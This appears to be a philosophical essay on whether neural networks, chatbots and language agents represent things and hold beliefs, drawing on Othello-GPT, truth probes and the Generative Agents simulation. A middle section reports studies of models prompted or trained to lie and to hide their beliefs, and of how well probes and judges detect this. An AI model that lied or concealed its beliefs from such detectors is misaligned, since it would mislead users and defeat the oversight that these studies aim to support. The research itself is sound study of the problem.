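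The impossible boards in the Othello experiment do something like what Williams wants. They separate the state of the board from the sequences of moves in the training games, and the network's predictions follow the board. But this doesn't show that the network represents physical boards or discs, since a program generated the 20 million random games without using any. If a different game had the same structure and used the same names for moves, an identical network could predict its moves too, just as one program could simulate either a war or a game of chess. We can reasonably say at most that the network's states represent positions in a game with this structure. These states still have content, because they can represent a square as "mine" when it isn't.

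### Breaking out of the text

The symbol-grounding problem, as Stevan Harnad formulated it in 1990, is how a system's symbols could have a meaning of their own rather than one that depends on the meanings in our heads. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller apply it to language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus listens in and learns which messages usually follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself. Its replies about coconuts may be sensible, but it has never seen a coconut and can't connect the word with anything in the world. Bender and Koller think that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

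Goldstein and Levinstein reply that such a model is causally connected to things like cats, because cats cause people to write about cats, and that text shapes the model. Williams is less optimistic about this link, because people also write about things that are absent, imaginary or still to come, so the word "coconut" is often a poor sign that coconuts are nearby. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a thing doesn't always have to cause its representation. A barometer can represent a coming storm because the drop in air pressure causes both its reading and the storm.

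Their more interesting reply is that the octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see. They admit there is little direct evidence that language models do this explicitly, but they cite a 2024 study by Shai and colleagues, who trained networks on the outputs of processes with hidden states. The networks' activations came to reflect how probable each hidden state was, given the outputs so far.

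Othello-GPT also recovered a hidden structure from its effects, so it supports this reply up to a point. But it also shows the reply's limits, because a hypothesis that something has a certain structure can be true of more than one thing. If the octopus can describe coconuts only in terms of other messages, it may work out how coconuts relate to trees and catapults without its thoughts being about coconuts in particular.

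Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that many current models process images as well as text. This limits how many systems the objection applies to but doesn't answer the objection for text-only models. Othello-GPT has no camera, but a camera above an Othello board would connect the states of a suitably trained network with actual discs, as a camera did for the chess program.

### Explaining how representation begins

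Wu asks how something that represents nothing first comes to represent anything. This problem remains even if we can say what a system's representations are about. Wu distinguishes it from symbol grounding, the problem of how symbols that a system already has could depend on something other than symbols.

According to Wu, the main theories of mind presuppose what they would need to explain here. Fodor thought people learn a concept by testing hypotheses that contain it, so the learner must already be able to represent it. In teleosemantics, a state gets its content from its usefulness to a system that already uses such states to guide its behavior. Some neuroscientists think the brain predicts its inputs from a model of their causes, but a model that distinguishes possible causes already represents them.

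Suppose we explain a system's first representation, R, by appealing to some earlier organisation, R*. If R* already represents things, we have to explain how R* arose, and an explanation of the same kind will appeal to R**. Wu claims only that these theories keep postponing an explanation of how representation begins, not that such an explanation is impossible.

The argument is persuasive against Fodor's picture of learning but weaker against teleosemantics. Like the car's fuel computer, Othello-GPT doesn't seem to need any representations before training. Training changes all its layers at once, so the encoding and its use can develop together. When the encoding improves slightly, later layers can reduce the network's prediction error by relying on it, and once they do, improving the encoding further can reduce that error again.

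Wu could reply that this explains only what Wu calls statistical encoding, which compresses regularities in data. Wu thinks language models have such encodings, but that neither the encodings nor the models' fluency shows that the models have made the transition to representation. If they had, we would expect them to follow content even where it differs from the statistics. As evidence that they often don't, Wu cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models were sensitive to irrelevant wording, or did worse when a logical task departed from common associations. Wu doesn't take these studies to prove that the models lack representations. The evidence is fairly weak, because people also reason worse about implausible material and the studies tested older models.

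On the impossible boards, Othello-GPT does what Wu would expect of a system with representations. It does less well on another of Wu's requirements, that misrepresentation should count as a failure within the system itself. When Li and colleagues changed a disc at one layer, the next layer sometimes changed it back, so they had to repeat the edit at several layers. The network still had the original moves, so the next layer may have worked out the board again from them without detecting a mistake, even though the reversal looks like a correction.

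### A board without a believer

The board encoding is a strong candidate for representation because it carries information about the board, the network uses it, and training probably favoured it for tracking positions in the game. Nanda and colleagues describe their edits as altering the model's "belief state" of the board, and describing the model this way is convenient for predicting its moves. But even if the encoding has content of its own, it plays too little of the role of a belief to count as one in any stronger sense.

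If Ann believes that the disc on D3 is hers, she can use this belief to choose a move, count her discs, or tell a friend who is winning. She can also use it to lose on purpose to a child. Othello-GPT uses the encoding only to predict the next move. We have also found no separate state in it that combines with the encoding the way a desire combines with a belief. The same is true of the version trained on championship games. It predicts moves that experts made in order to win, but it would have been trained in the same way if they had been trying to lose.

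There is also no reason to call its attitude to the board belief rather than imagination. Suppose we give Othello-GPT the moves of a real championship game, and then the same moves from a game in a novel. It encodes the same board and makes the same predictions. Someone reading the novel could picture that board without believing that it existed. She wouldn't go looking for it, and if a friend asked who had won last year's championship, she wouldn't name the character in the novel. Othello-GPT does nothing that would distinguish believing that the disc on D3 is mine from imagining that it is.

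## A chatbot asked a question of fact

Othello-GPT encoded a board but used it only to predict moves, whereas a chatbot can do more with what its network encodes. If we ask one "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", it will probably answer "Yes", and if we then say we want to see the Australian parliament, it can tell us where to fly. This looks much more like believing something, although the language model behind the chatbot also works by predicting what comes next.

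The chatbot's software puts our question after some instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe how the embeddings pass through many layers. In each layer, attention heads like those in Othello-GPT copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the numbers for "capital" come to depend on the word "Canberra" before it. A small network then transforms each token's numbers separately. The model uses the last token's final numbers to calculate how probable each next token is. Suppose it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.97 and "No" 0.02. The software picks one of the more probable tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

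The "Yes" is therefore a likely continuation, whether or not it also expresses a belief. It may be likely only because the model has learned that people like to hear "yes", or that "Canberra" and "capital of Australia" often occur together. A representationalist would say that the answer expresses a belief only if an inner state that represents Canberra as the capital helps produce it. That state should also have other effects, such as leading the model to answer "No" about Sydney, and it should change if the model gets good evidence that the capital has moved. A dispositionalist like Schwitzgebel would look only for this wider pattern of responses. To have the belief, the model would also have to take it to be true that Canberra is the capital, not just suppose so for the sake of the conversation.

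### Four standards for a belief

We can find out how confident a person is by offering her bets. This doesn't work with a chatbot, because we can't pay it and have no reason to think it wants money. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking inside the model for a representation of truth. They mean some way in which the model marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less probable, and uses the mark to work out what to write. They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to different degrees:

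- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right about things we would expect the model to know, such as capital cities.
- Coherence: if the model marks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, it marks "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" as false and "Australia's capital is Canberra" as true. It also marks combinations, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia and Paris is the capital of France".
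- Uniformity: the model marks truth in the same way whatever the subject, so one method of reading the marks works for cities, numbers and people.
- Use: the marks help to determine what the model writes.

If the marks are degrees of confidence, coherence means roughly following the rules of probability. For any sentences A and B, for example:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why language models do so well. They compare this requirement to Davidson's view that we can't begin to interpret a stranger unless we assume that she is mostly right about obvious things. Once a method of reading the marks works on settled facts, we can use it to look for false beliefs.

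Accuracy alone isn't enough, because on settled facts many other properties coincide with truth. A sentence about Canberra is true, easy to check online, and believed by most people who have an opinion, and a model could be marking any of these properties. We can't separate them by testing sentences about free will or the future of the economy, because we don't know the right answers. Coherence isn't enough either, because everything that is true in a consistent novel is also coherent. Even a mark that is accurate, coherent and uniform might not affect anything the model writes.

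Uniformity is the least convincing of the four requirements. Herrmann and Levinstein want it partly because it lets us read a model's beliefs and predict what the model will do in new areas, which is a good reason for an engineer to hope for it. But if a model marked truths about numbers in one way and truths about cities in another, and used both marks properly, it would be harder to read but would not obviously have fewer beliefs.

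### Looking for truth with a probe

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. The probes were highly accurate, but their data contained no negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the method on common facts with negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing, depending on the layer and the training method. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't fix the problem. Burns and colleagues had developed a method that looks for coherence and doesn't require sentences labeled as true or false, but it also failed on negations.

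Later work suggests why. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report a finding by Bürger and colleagues that models encode truth along two directions in the space of activations. One direction separates true statements from false ones in general, while the other reverses when a statement is negated. We can see what follows from a simplified version. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The relevant part of the activations is

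*x* = *t* *g* + *t* *n* *h*

where *g* is the general direction and *h* is the one that reverses. Suppose *g* and *h* are at right angles and have length 1. In a dataset without negations, *n* is always 1, so nothing distinguishes *g* from *h*, and a probe may well measure how far the activations point along their sum:

*x* · (*g* + *h*) = *t* + *t* *n*

The probe separates true ordinary statements, which score 2, from false ones, which score −2, but it gives every negated statement a score of 0, whether true or false. If *h* were longer than *g*, the probe would classify true negated statements as false and false ones as true. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can isolate *g*, and Bürger and colleagues say that this direction also works for new topics.

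Friedman and Duede also describe work by Marks and Tegmark, who found that large enough models separate true statements from false ones in a way that carries over between datasets. They could make a model treat a true statement as false by changing its activations. This is some evidence that the model uses this distinction, although Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence of use is unclear. Bao and colleagues (2025) studied whether truth directions carry over to logical transformations of a statement and to question answering. Friedman and Duede cite their work as a sign that probes can overcome many of the early problems.

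The results from 2026 are more discouraging. Many of them concern lying. A liar says what she doesn't believe, so a good lie detector for models would have to pick up what they believe. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested two probes, a classifier that used the probabilities a model gave to its words, and a judge that read the reasoning a model wrote out before answering. On 31 models that were instructed or otherwise prompted to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. The probes and the classifier did much worse on these. The judge still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (chance is 0.5), but this was partly because Cooney had used the models' written reasoning to check what they believed. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims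 about what models believe.

### A model that plays a flat-earther

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked what probes find when a model speaks as someone with false beliefs. They gave three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, instructions such as "You are a staunch flat-earther". The 15 characters also included a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*, and each got about 100 questions on which the character would be wrong. The models answered the same questions as ordinary assistants. After the researchers had checked the results by hand, they had 8,916 answers.

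They defined a model's "default belief" as the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie. They sampled five such answers to each question and dropped questions that the assistant got wrong. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random answer that agrees with the default belief above a random one that contradicts it. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every such pair in the wrong order.

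Most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But the true answers all followed the assistant's instructions and the false ones all followed a character's, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character's instructions. They also tested whether probes confuse truth with how likely an answer is, with what a character believes, or with obedience. In the obedience test, a model has to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. These are some of the scores for Llama:

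| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own instructions | Both answers after the character's instructions | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
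| The researchers' new training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the obedience test, these four earlier probes usually ranked a false answer that followed the instructions above a true answer that did not. The new probe's perfect score on this test is unsurprising, because it was also trained on questions with instructions to answer incorrectly. Its score with the characters is more impressive, because it was trained only on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. Other confusions may remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three special tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed a character's instructions.

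When a model plays a flat-earther, its activations still seem to carry the information that the Earth is round. This doesn't establish that the model still believes it, as an actor playing the part would, because a real flat-earther also knows what everybody else thinks about the Earth. If the new probe detects what most people accept, it would get the same scores even if the model temporarily had no belief about the Earth's shape or a false one. Von Klinski and colleagues also didn't test whether the models use the information the probe reads. That information at least doesn't determine what a model says about the Earth while it is playing the flat-earther.

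### Explaining the answer without belief

Some philosophers think we can explain the chatbot's answer without attributing a belief to it. In 2022, Murray Shanahan argued that a "bare-bones" language model doesn't really know anything, since "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein quote this line and give a reply like the one to the "stochastic parrots" objection: a model trained only to predict text may track the truth because doing so helps it predict. They compare this to natural selection, which favored ancestors who had descendants but still led them to track the truth about some things.

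*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two strategies for showing that language models don't have mental states. One of them, the robustness strategy, relies on the models' failures. If a pupil does well on her own teacher's arithmetic tests but only guesses on other teachers' tests, we suspect that she memorised the answers. Similarly, if a chatbot says that Canberra is the capital of Australia but changes its answer when we reword the question, we have less reason to credit it with a belief.

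Grzankowski and colleagues accept that failures can be evidence, but they give several reasons for caution:

- A model may have an ability that something else prevents it from showing. Models used to miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry", but they receive the word in pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake is more like bad eyesight than bad counting.
- People make similar mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although it was Noah's Ark.
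- It is hard to say how different a new question must be from the training examples to count as a fair test, since people also rely on practice.
- We would need to know which human habits are essential to belief. People feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts them, but a belief might not require that.

These replies work well against objections based on one or two failures. They are less effective if failures are common, because being able to use an answer for many purposes is a large part of believing it. A chatbot that named Canberra as Australia's capital only in quiz questions would lack the belief, rather than have it and fail to show it.

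The second strategy appeals to causal history, which includes both a model's training and the process that produces an answer. Sometimes the argument is that this history makes belief superfluous, because matrix multiplication or next-token prediction already explains the output. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such an explanation makes belief superfluous only if it competes with an explanation in terms of belief and is better. Nerve cells also explain what we say, and most people don't think that explanation competes with one in terms of our beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues add that explanations in terms of matrix multiplication or next-token prediction predict very little. For example, "it predicts the next token" would be just as true of a model that answered "Sydney".

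Instead of believing that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the model may have learned only that "Canberra" and "capital of Australia" go together. If so, it should do badly when we add "not" or ask a question that depends on the fact without using those words. A sceptic can test this, and such failures would be stronger evidence against belief than any general remark about prediction.

Another objection is that models have the wrong history for certain mental states. Bender and colleagues argued that a model's text can't come from an intent to communicate, since its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might learn to represent what people think, especially when trained on their ratings, and that we know too little about minds to say which histories they require. But they think causal history matters in some cases. For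 example, they say that because models learn from people's descriptions of their own experiences, we can explain why a model outputs "I am conscious" without supposing that it is.

Grzankowski and colleagues end with a view they call modest inflationism. They hold that people's readiness to say that chatbots believe and want things is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to think that chatbots do, as long as we can understand these states in undemanding terms. Fodor's account of belief, for example, doesn't require feelings. It may leave out much of what human belief involves, but it could still describe a real kind of mental state, which they call "F-belief". They suggest as a working hypothesis that language models sometimes have F-beliefs.

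F-belief requires content and a role, so it isn't a deflated notion, and whether a chatbot has any F-beliefs depends on evidence like that from probes. What people say about chatbots adds little. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, reports a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. If the way people talk about chatbots is evidence that chatbots have beliefs, these answers should be some evidence that chatbots are conscious. Yet Grzankowski and colleagues, including Shevlin, advise much more caution about consciousness. The case for chatbot belief therefore depends on the claim that belief is undemanding, not on what people say.

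### Does the answer mean anything?

A more radical objection is that the chatbot's answer means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models lack them. If they are right, "Yes, Canberra is the capital" doesn't mean that Canberra is the capital, so it can't express that belief.

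Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in the window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would say that Sita said something false, although her listeners would naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. So what she said depends on what she intended. They extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and something has to connect the speaker with one of them. The intentions needn't be explicit. Sita only needs to have a concept of the animal and link it with the word "bat", and that concept has to explain why she says the word.

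They think language models lack even this. A model's software splits text into pieces, called tokens, that often aren't units of meaning. The letters "bat" get the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. Training teaches a model only which tokens tend to go together, and the same kind of network can process sequences of amino acids. They say we understand a chatbot's answers only as we might read a sentence in a trail that an ant happened to leave in the sand. We pretend that a competent speaker produced the answer and give it what they call "ersatz meaning". We can still learn things this way, because the interpretation that makes an answer relevant is often also true.

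The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step. After that, attention heads mix in information from earlier words, so the numbers for "bat" after "the cave was full of" can differ from those after "the cricketer broke his". Researchers can test whether they differ in a way that matches the two meanings. Splitting words needn't matter much either. Othello-GPT learned how the squares were related, even though nothing in its input marked two squares as neighbours.

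Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose texts look exactly like ours but mean something very different. A model trained on those texts would turn out the same as one trained on ours, so they conclude that a model's outputs aren't sensitive to meaning. But the Twin Earth thought experiment raised the same problem for people, and people's words still have meaning. The argument shows only that what is inside a model can't determine what its words refer to.

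Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that a model's causal connections can settle this without any intentions. They argue that theories of reference are too closely modelled on people, and that a system can refer to whatever is the dominant source of the information it received in training. Most of what a model has learned with the name "Canberra" comes from the city, by way of many writers, so on their view the name refers to the city. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the main source of what a model has learned with that name, the model would refer to him even when telling another Muhammad his credit score. They add that an effect doesn't automatically represent its cause. Both objections are fair, but they count most against a theory based only on a word's overall history. If a model keeps its information about different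 Muhammads separate and uses the right information in each conversation, we have a better reason to say which one it is talking about.

Cappelen and Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog*, a 2025 book manuscript that argues AI systems have the full range of cognitive states but leaves open whether they are conscious. According to Friedman and Duede, it adopts a list of eight features that desires typically have and counts a system as having desires if it has enough of them. The features include a disposition to do whatever the system believes will bring about a certain result, pleasure when the result seems to have come about, and attention to information that bears on it. No single feature is essential, so a chatbot that felt no pleasure could still have desires. The same approach suits belief, and the list already connects belief to desire, since a system has the first feature only if it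 has beliefs about what its actions will achieve.

They also deny that evidence from inside a model is either necessary or sufficient for finding mental states. A brain might contain a module that constrains what its neurons do without belonging to any neural circuit. Nobody would discover the module by recording neurons, yet we would need it to explain how the brain works. A failed probe therefore wouldn't show that a chatbot has no belief about Canberra. This warning about probes is useful, but Block's lookup table could have many of the features that show in behaviour, so an approach that relies on counting those features needs some other reason to exclude the table.

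### Pretending and accepting

Shevlin compares three ways of thinking about chatbots, setting aside whether their states are conscious or meet a strict theory of content. On the "mindless machines" view, it is false and inappropriate to say that chatbots have mental states. Shevlin answers one common argument for this view much as Grzankowski and colleagues do, by pointing out that describing a system's algorithm doesn't rule out describing its psychology too. But he thinks the mechanism matters for some mental states. People with aphantasia, who report no mental images, can still judge whether two rotated shapes match. We say that they manage without images, not that they use a different kind of mental image. Shevlin calls concepts like that of a mental image "deep" because they depend on how a system does something, and he thinks the concepts of belief and desire are relatively "shallow".

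The "mere roleplayers" view develops a 2023 proposal by Shanahan and colleagues to treat a chatbot's apparent beliefs and desires like those of a fictional character. This works well for some of the odd things chatbots say about themselves. For example, when Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending business, Claude said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. But an improvising actor has her own beliefs and intentions, which explain why her character makes sense. If nothing in a chatbot has beliefs or intentions, something else must explain why its character makes sense.

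Shevlin thinks the idea that a model simply stitches together human writing fits early models better than current ones, which keep up a stable character, look things up and respond to what they find. He seems right that stitching isn't enough to explain what current models do, but this doesn't show that there is an actor behind the character. To recommend the right flight, a chatbot needs information about where the capital is, but it doesn't need to be someone pretending to be an assistant.

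Shevlin prefers to see chatbots as "minimal cognitive agents" that have beliefs to a limited degree. He suggests several dimensions along which a state can be more or less like a typical belief, such as how it responds to evidence, how widely the system uses it in reasoning, and how much emotion goes with it. Human beliefs vary in these ways too. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but often don't work out what else would follow. A chess computer's states are useful only in chess, while a chatbot's cover almost everything people write about. Shevlin's account describes chatbots well, but it sets the theory of content aside, so a state could score highly on every dimension and still get its content from us.

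Friedman and Duede think Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it causes more trouble for probes. To accept something is to treat it as settled for some practical purpose. A barrister may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one setting to another, while acceptance can change with what is at stake. But both can guide what someone says and be fairly coherent. So if a probe shows that the model treats "Canberra is the capital" as true, we still can't tell whether the model believes it or accepts it.

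To separate them, we have to watch the chatbot in different situations. We could quiz it about Canberra, let it book an expensive flight to the capital, offer it a reward for saying "Sydney", and then show it a reliable report that the capital has moved. If it has a belief, only the report should change what it treats as true, although the reward might change what it says. Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability in question. They borrow their main argument from neuroscience. Researchers had studied weakly electric fish by applying electrical signals to the whole body. They did not realise that prey produce narrower signals until they watched the fish hunt. By imitating those signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

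Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because models could do so little, and that reason is weaker now that chatbots search the web and use other software. But behaviour alone can't settle the question, as the lookup table shows. Friedman and Duede can accept this, because they want to know when we can trust and control models, and they think we can often find out without deciding whether models believe anything. The best way to decide would be to study inner states and behaviour together. If one inner state guided the chatbot in the quiz and at the booking site, survived the offer of a reward, and changed after the report, that would be much better evidence of belief than a probe's score.

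### Who would have the belief?

If the "Yes" does express a belief, it is not obvious whose belief it is. It could belong to the model, meaning the trained network with its fixed connections. The new probe's success suggests that some of what the network has learned about the world stays available whichever character it plays. But the same network may be generating replies to thousands of people at once, including one reply that the Earth is round and another that it is flat. The network also learns nothing from these conversations unless someone trains it further.

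The belief might instead belong to the character the model is playing. The flat-earther may believe the Earth is flat only in the sense that Sherlock Holmes believes Moriarty is dangerous, and Holmes has no beliefs outside the stories. The helpful assistant is also a character that training has taught the model to play, so if the flat-earther's beliefs are only fictional, we need a reason to treat the assistant's differently. Von Klinski and colleagues judge lies by what the assistant would say, but they choose this standard for safety, since a false answer can do the same harm whoever the model is pretending to be.

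The belief might instead belong to the conversation. Friedman and Duede describe experiments in which Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views on issues such as banning single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as which kind of cutlery to use. The models then debated the issue, faced attempts to persuade them, or read about it. Afterwards, many of their stated views had shifted, and so had their choices. Von Klinski and colleagues cite Lampinen and colleagues (2026), who found that a model's inner representations of truth can drift a long way during a conversation. Shevlin points out that much of what a chatbot picks up from a user lasts only as long as the conversation, or stays within that user's account.

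The best candidate for the believer is the model as it runs on a particular conversation. Suppose a user says that she lives in Perth and later asks how far she is from the capital. The chatbot needs to combine what she told it with the fact that the capital is Canberra. The trained network doesn't contain the fact about her, and the conversation may never have mentioned Canberra, so neither works well alone as the believer. On this view, there would be thousands of believers who agree about Canberra because they use the same trained network, but only one with a belief about where this user lives.

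This also makes the flat-earther easier to deal with. The model in that conversation might believe that the Earth is round and be playing a part, or its instructions might have changed what it treats as true. To find out which, we could have it plan a real flight from Sydney to Santiago while it stays in character. If it says that the Earth is flat but picks the shortest route on a globe, it is probably only playing a part.

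## A software agent that plans from its own written records

A language agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. It saves descriptions of what happens as text, looks up the relevant ones later, and uses the model to decide what to do next. It can therefore keep information that a chatbot might lose when a conversation ends. If this text plays the role of belief, we could find out what the agent believes by reading its files, without a probe.

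The central example in the main philosophical argument that such agents have beliefs comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). Park and colleagues built a simulated village called Smallville, where one model, GPT-3.5, runs 25 characters. Each character starts with a paragraph about their job, habits and friends, which the program splits into separate records. In a footnote, Park and colleagues compare the characters to animated Disney characters and say that describing them as taking actions is shorthand that doesn't imply genuine agency. It is hard to explain how the system works without the same shorthand.

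### An empty refrigerator

Isabella works at the village café, and one of her records might be "The refrigerator is empty". We can trace how the system uses this record, with some invented details.

The sentence starts as an entry in the game's data. When Isabella comes near the refrigerator, the program adds the sentence to her "memory stream", a dated list of everything she has observed. This resembles perception, because being near a thing normally produces a record of its state. But the record arrives in words, so no part of the agent has to identify the refrigerator from an image.

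The next morning, while she is still in her bedroom, the program has to plan her breakfast. Her stream is too long to give to the model in full, so the program scores each record:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by 0.5% for each hour of game time since the program last retrieved the record. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the model assigned when the record was new, with brushing teeth near the bottom and a break-up near the top. Relevance is how closely the record's embedding matches that of the current situation. The program rescales all three to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. Three of Isabella's records might get these scores:

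| Record | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator is empty | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Isabella and Maria are talking about a party | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Maria is studying for a chemistry test | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The record about the refrigerator comes first because it matters for breakfast, even though the refrigerator is out of sight. The model reads the record along with a description of Isabella, and writes a plan to buy eggs at eight. The program stores the plan and walks her towards the market. The record has combined with a goal to produce an action, as the belief about rain did in the toy theory about umbrellas. The same record could also lead Isabella to tell Maria to bring food, if Maria offered to come and cook.

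Suppose someone filled the refrigerator overnight, and Isabella passes it on her way out. The program adds "The refrigerator is full" to her stream and uses the model to determine whether she should react or carry on. If she should react, the program rewrites her plan from that moment. Similarly, when a user set Isabella's stove to "burning" while she was making breakfast, she turned it off and started breakfast again.

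However, the stream is a complete record, so the old sentence stays in it. The next time Isabella needs breakfast, the program may retrieve both sentences, and the model has to identify the current one. If we read the old sentence as a diary entry, it is still true of the evening it describes, but it isn't by itself a belief about what is in the refrigerator now. The agents' maps of the village are more like beliefs in this respect. Each agent's map records the places and objects it has seen and the state they were in. The map can become false while the agent is elsewhere, and the program updates it when the agent returns.

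The program also uses the records as premises. When the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, it gives the model the last 100 records and prompts it for general questions they could answer. It then retrieves relevant records and prompts the model to draw conclusions from them and cite the supporting records by number. From records of a student called Klaus reading and writing, the model concluded that he was dedicated to his research. Without such conclusions, Klaus said he would most like to spend an hour with Wolfgang, the neighbour he ran into most often, but with them he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

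### Beliefs written in English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that agents like these have beliefs and desires according to almost every major theory. They suggest that the best candidate for an agent's belief that P is a sentence in its memory stream that means that P, and that the best candidate for a desire that P is a sentence of the form "You desire that P".

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is a Valentine's Day party. The researchers gave Isabella the intention to hold one, and she then invited guests and decorated the café with Maria's help. According to dispositionalists who don't require feelings, she wants the party if she tends to act in ways that would bring it about were her beliefs true. Interpretationists ask whether beliefs and desires explain her behaviour well, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that little else connects her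 many conversations, which is the kind of pattern Bennett's unity condition requires. They exaggerate slightly in saying that she met every resident to invite them, since only 12 of the other 24 had heard about the party by the end, but inviting half the village still takes many different conversations with one aim.

Dispositionalists who require feelings for belief, such as Schwitzgebel, would be more doubtful. On his view, if the agents feel nothing, they are at best borderline believers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if we met intelligent aliens, we could know that they had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious.

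Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think representationalism also supports their view. Fodor requires beliefs to be true or false, to have effects, and mostly to follow the generalisations of common-sense psychology. English sentences can be true or false, and the records clearly have effects, since an agent called Abigail denied knowing her acquaintance Rajiv when researchers cut her off from her recorded observations. We can also predict what the agents will do from the contents of their files. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents have a language of thought, and that it is English.

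This last claim seems wrong. The model has to turn each sentence into lists of numbers before using it, so the words in the files have only what Block calls inherited meaning. The agent therefore keeps its notes in English but probably doesn't think in it. A representationalist could still count the notes as stored beliefs, but would want to know what the model's own states represent.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think Lewis's functionalism more or less directly implies that the agents have beliefs and desires, since the designers built the agents' files to work the way common sense says beliefs and desires work. They concede that psychofunctionalists, who use scientific psychology to define the role of belief, may not count the agents as believers, because the agents work so differently from people.

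How much the differences between these agents and people matter depends on how detailed the psychological theory is. Both find it easier to recall what is recent, important and relevant, but they differ greatly in detail. For example, people don't keep a word-for-word list of everything they have seen. If we insist on that much detail, however, we also have to deny beliefs to Block's Martians. It seems better to ask which details affect what belief does, and keeping contradictory sentences side by side may be one of them.

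### The novelist and the marionette

A shopping list can be true or false about what we need, and it can cause someone to go to the market, but its content is still derived. Satisfying Fodor's conditions therefore doesn't show that an agent's records have content of their own.

Isabella's records depend on English more than the enriched thermostat's symbols did. Renaming COLD made no difference to the thermostat, but if we replaced "refrigerator" with "X47" throughout her files, the model might no longer connect the appliance with food. The word "refrigerator" guides her only because the model has learned how people use it. But unlike the reader of a shopping list, the model is part of the same system as the records, so whether they mean anything to the agent depends largely on whether the model's own states have content.

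The rest of the program helps determine what the record is about. It adds the sentence when a particular refrigerator is empty and changes that refrigerator's state when Isabella fills it. These links resemble the camera and arm that connected the chess program to its pieces. The refrigerator exists only in the game's data, but Isabella's record of it can still be false.

If the model reads the records, perhaps the model also has the beliefs. When John sees his son Eddy out for a walk, the program gives the model a description of John and asks whether he should react and then what he would say, as a novelist might ask herself about a character.

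Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a novelist who works out every step of her plot from her characters' beliefs and desires. To avoid saying that the characters really have those beliefs, they compare the characters to a marionette. However lifelike a marionette's movements are, we explain each one by the puppeteer's thoughts about it. They suggest that a system has mental states only if we can explain its behaviour without appealing to someone else's mental states about that behaviour. They think this condition also rules out mental states for companies. Microsoft can sue Google only if some lawyer files the papers, and she does so because of her beliefs about Microsoft's actions.

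This condition causes trouble for their own view. If the model has beliefs about what Isabella will do, she looks like its marionette. If the model has no beliefs, she isn't a marionette, but it is less plausible that the model understands her records well enough for them to be beliefs.

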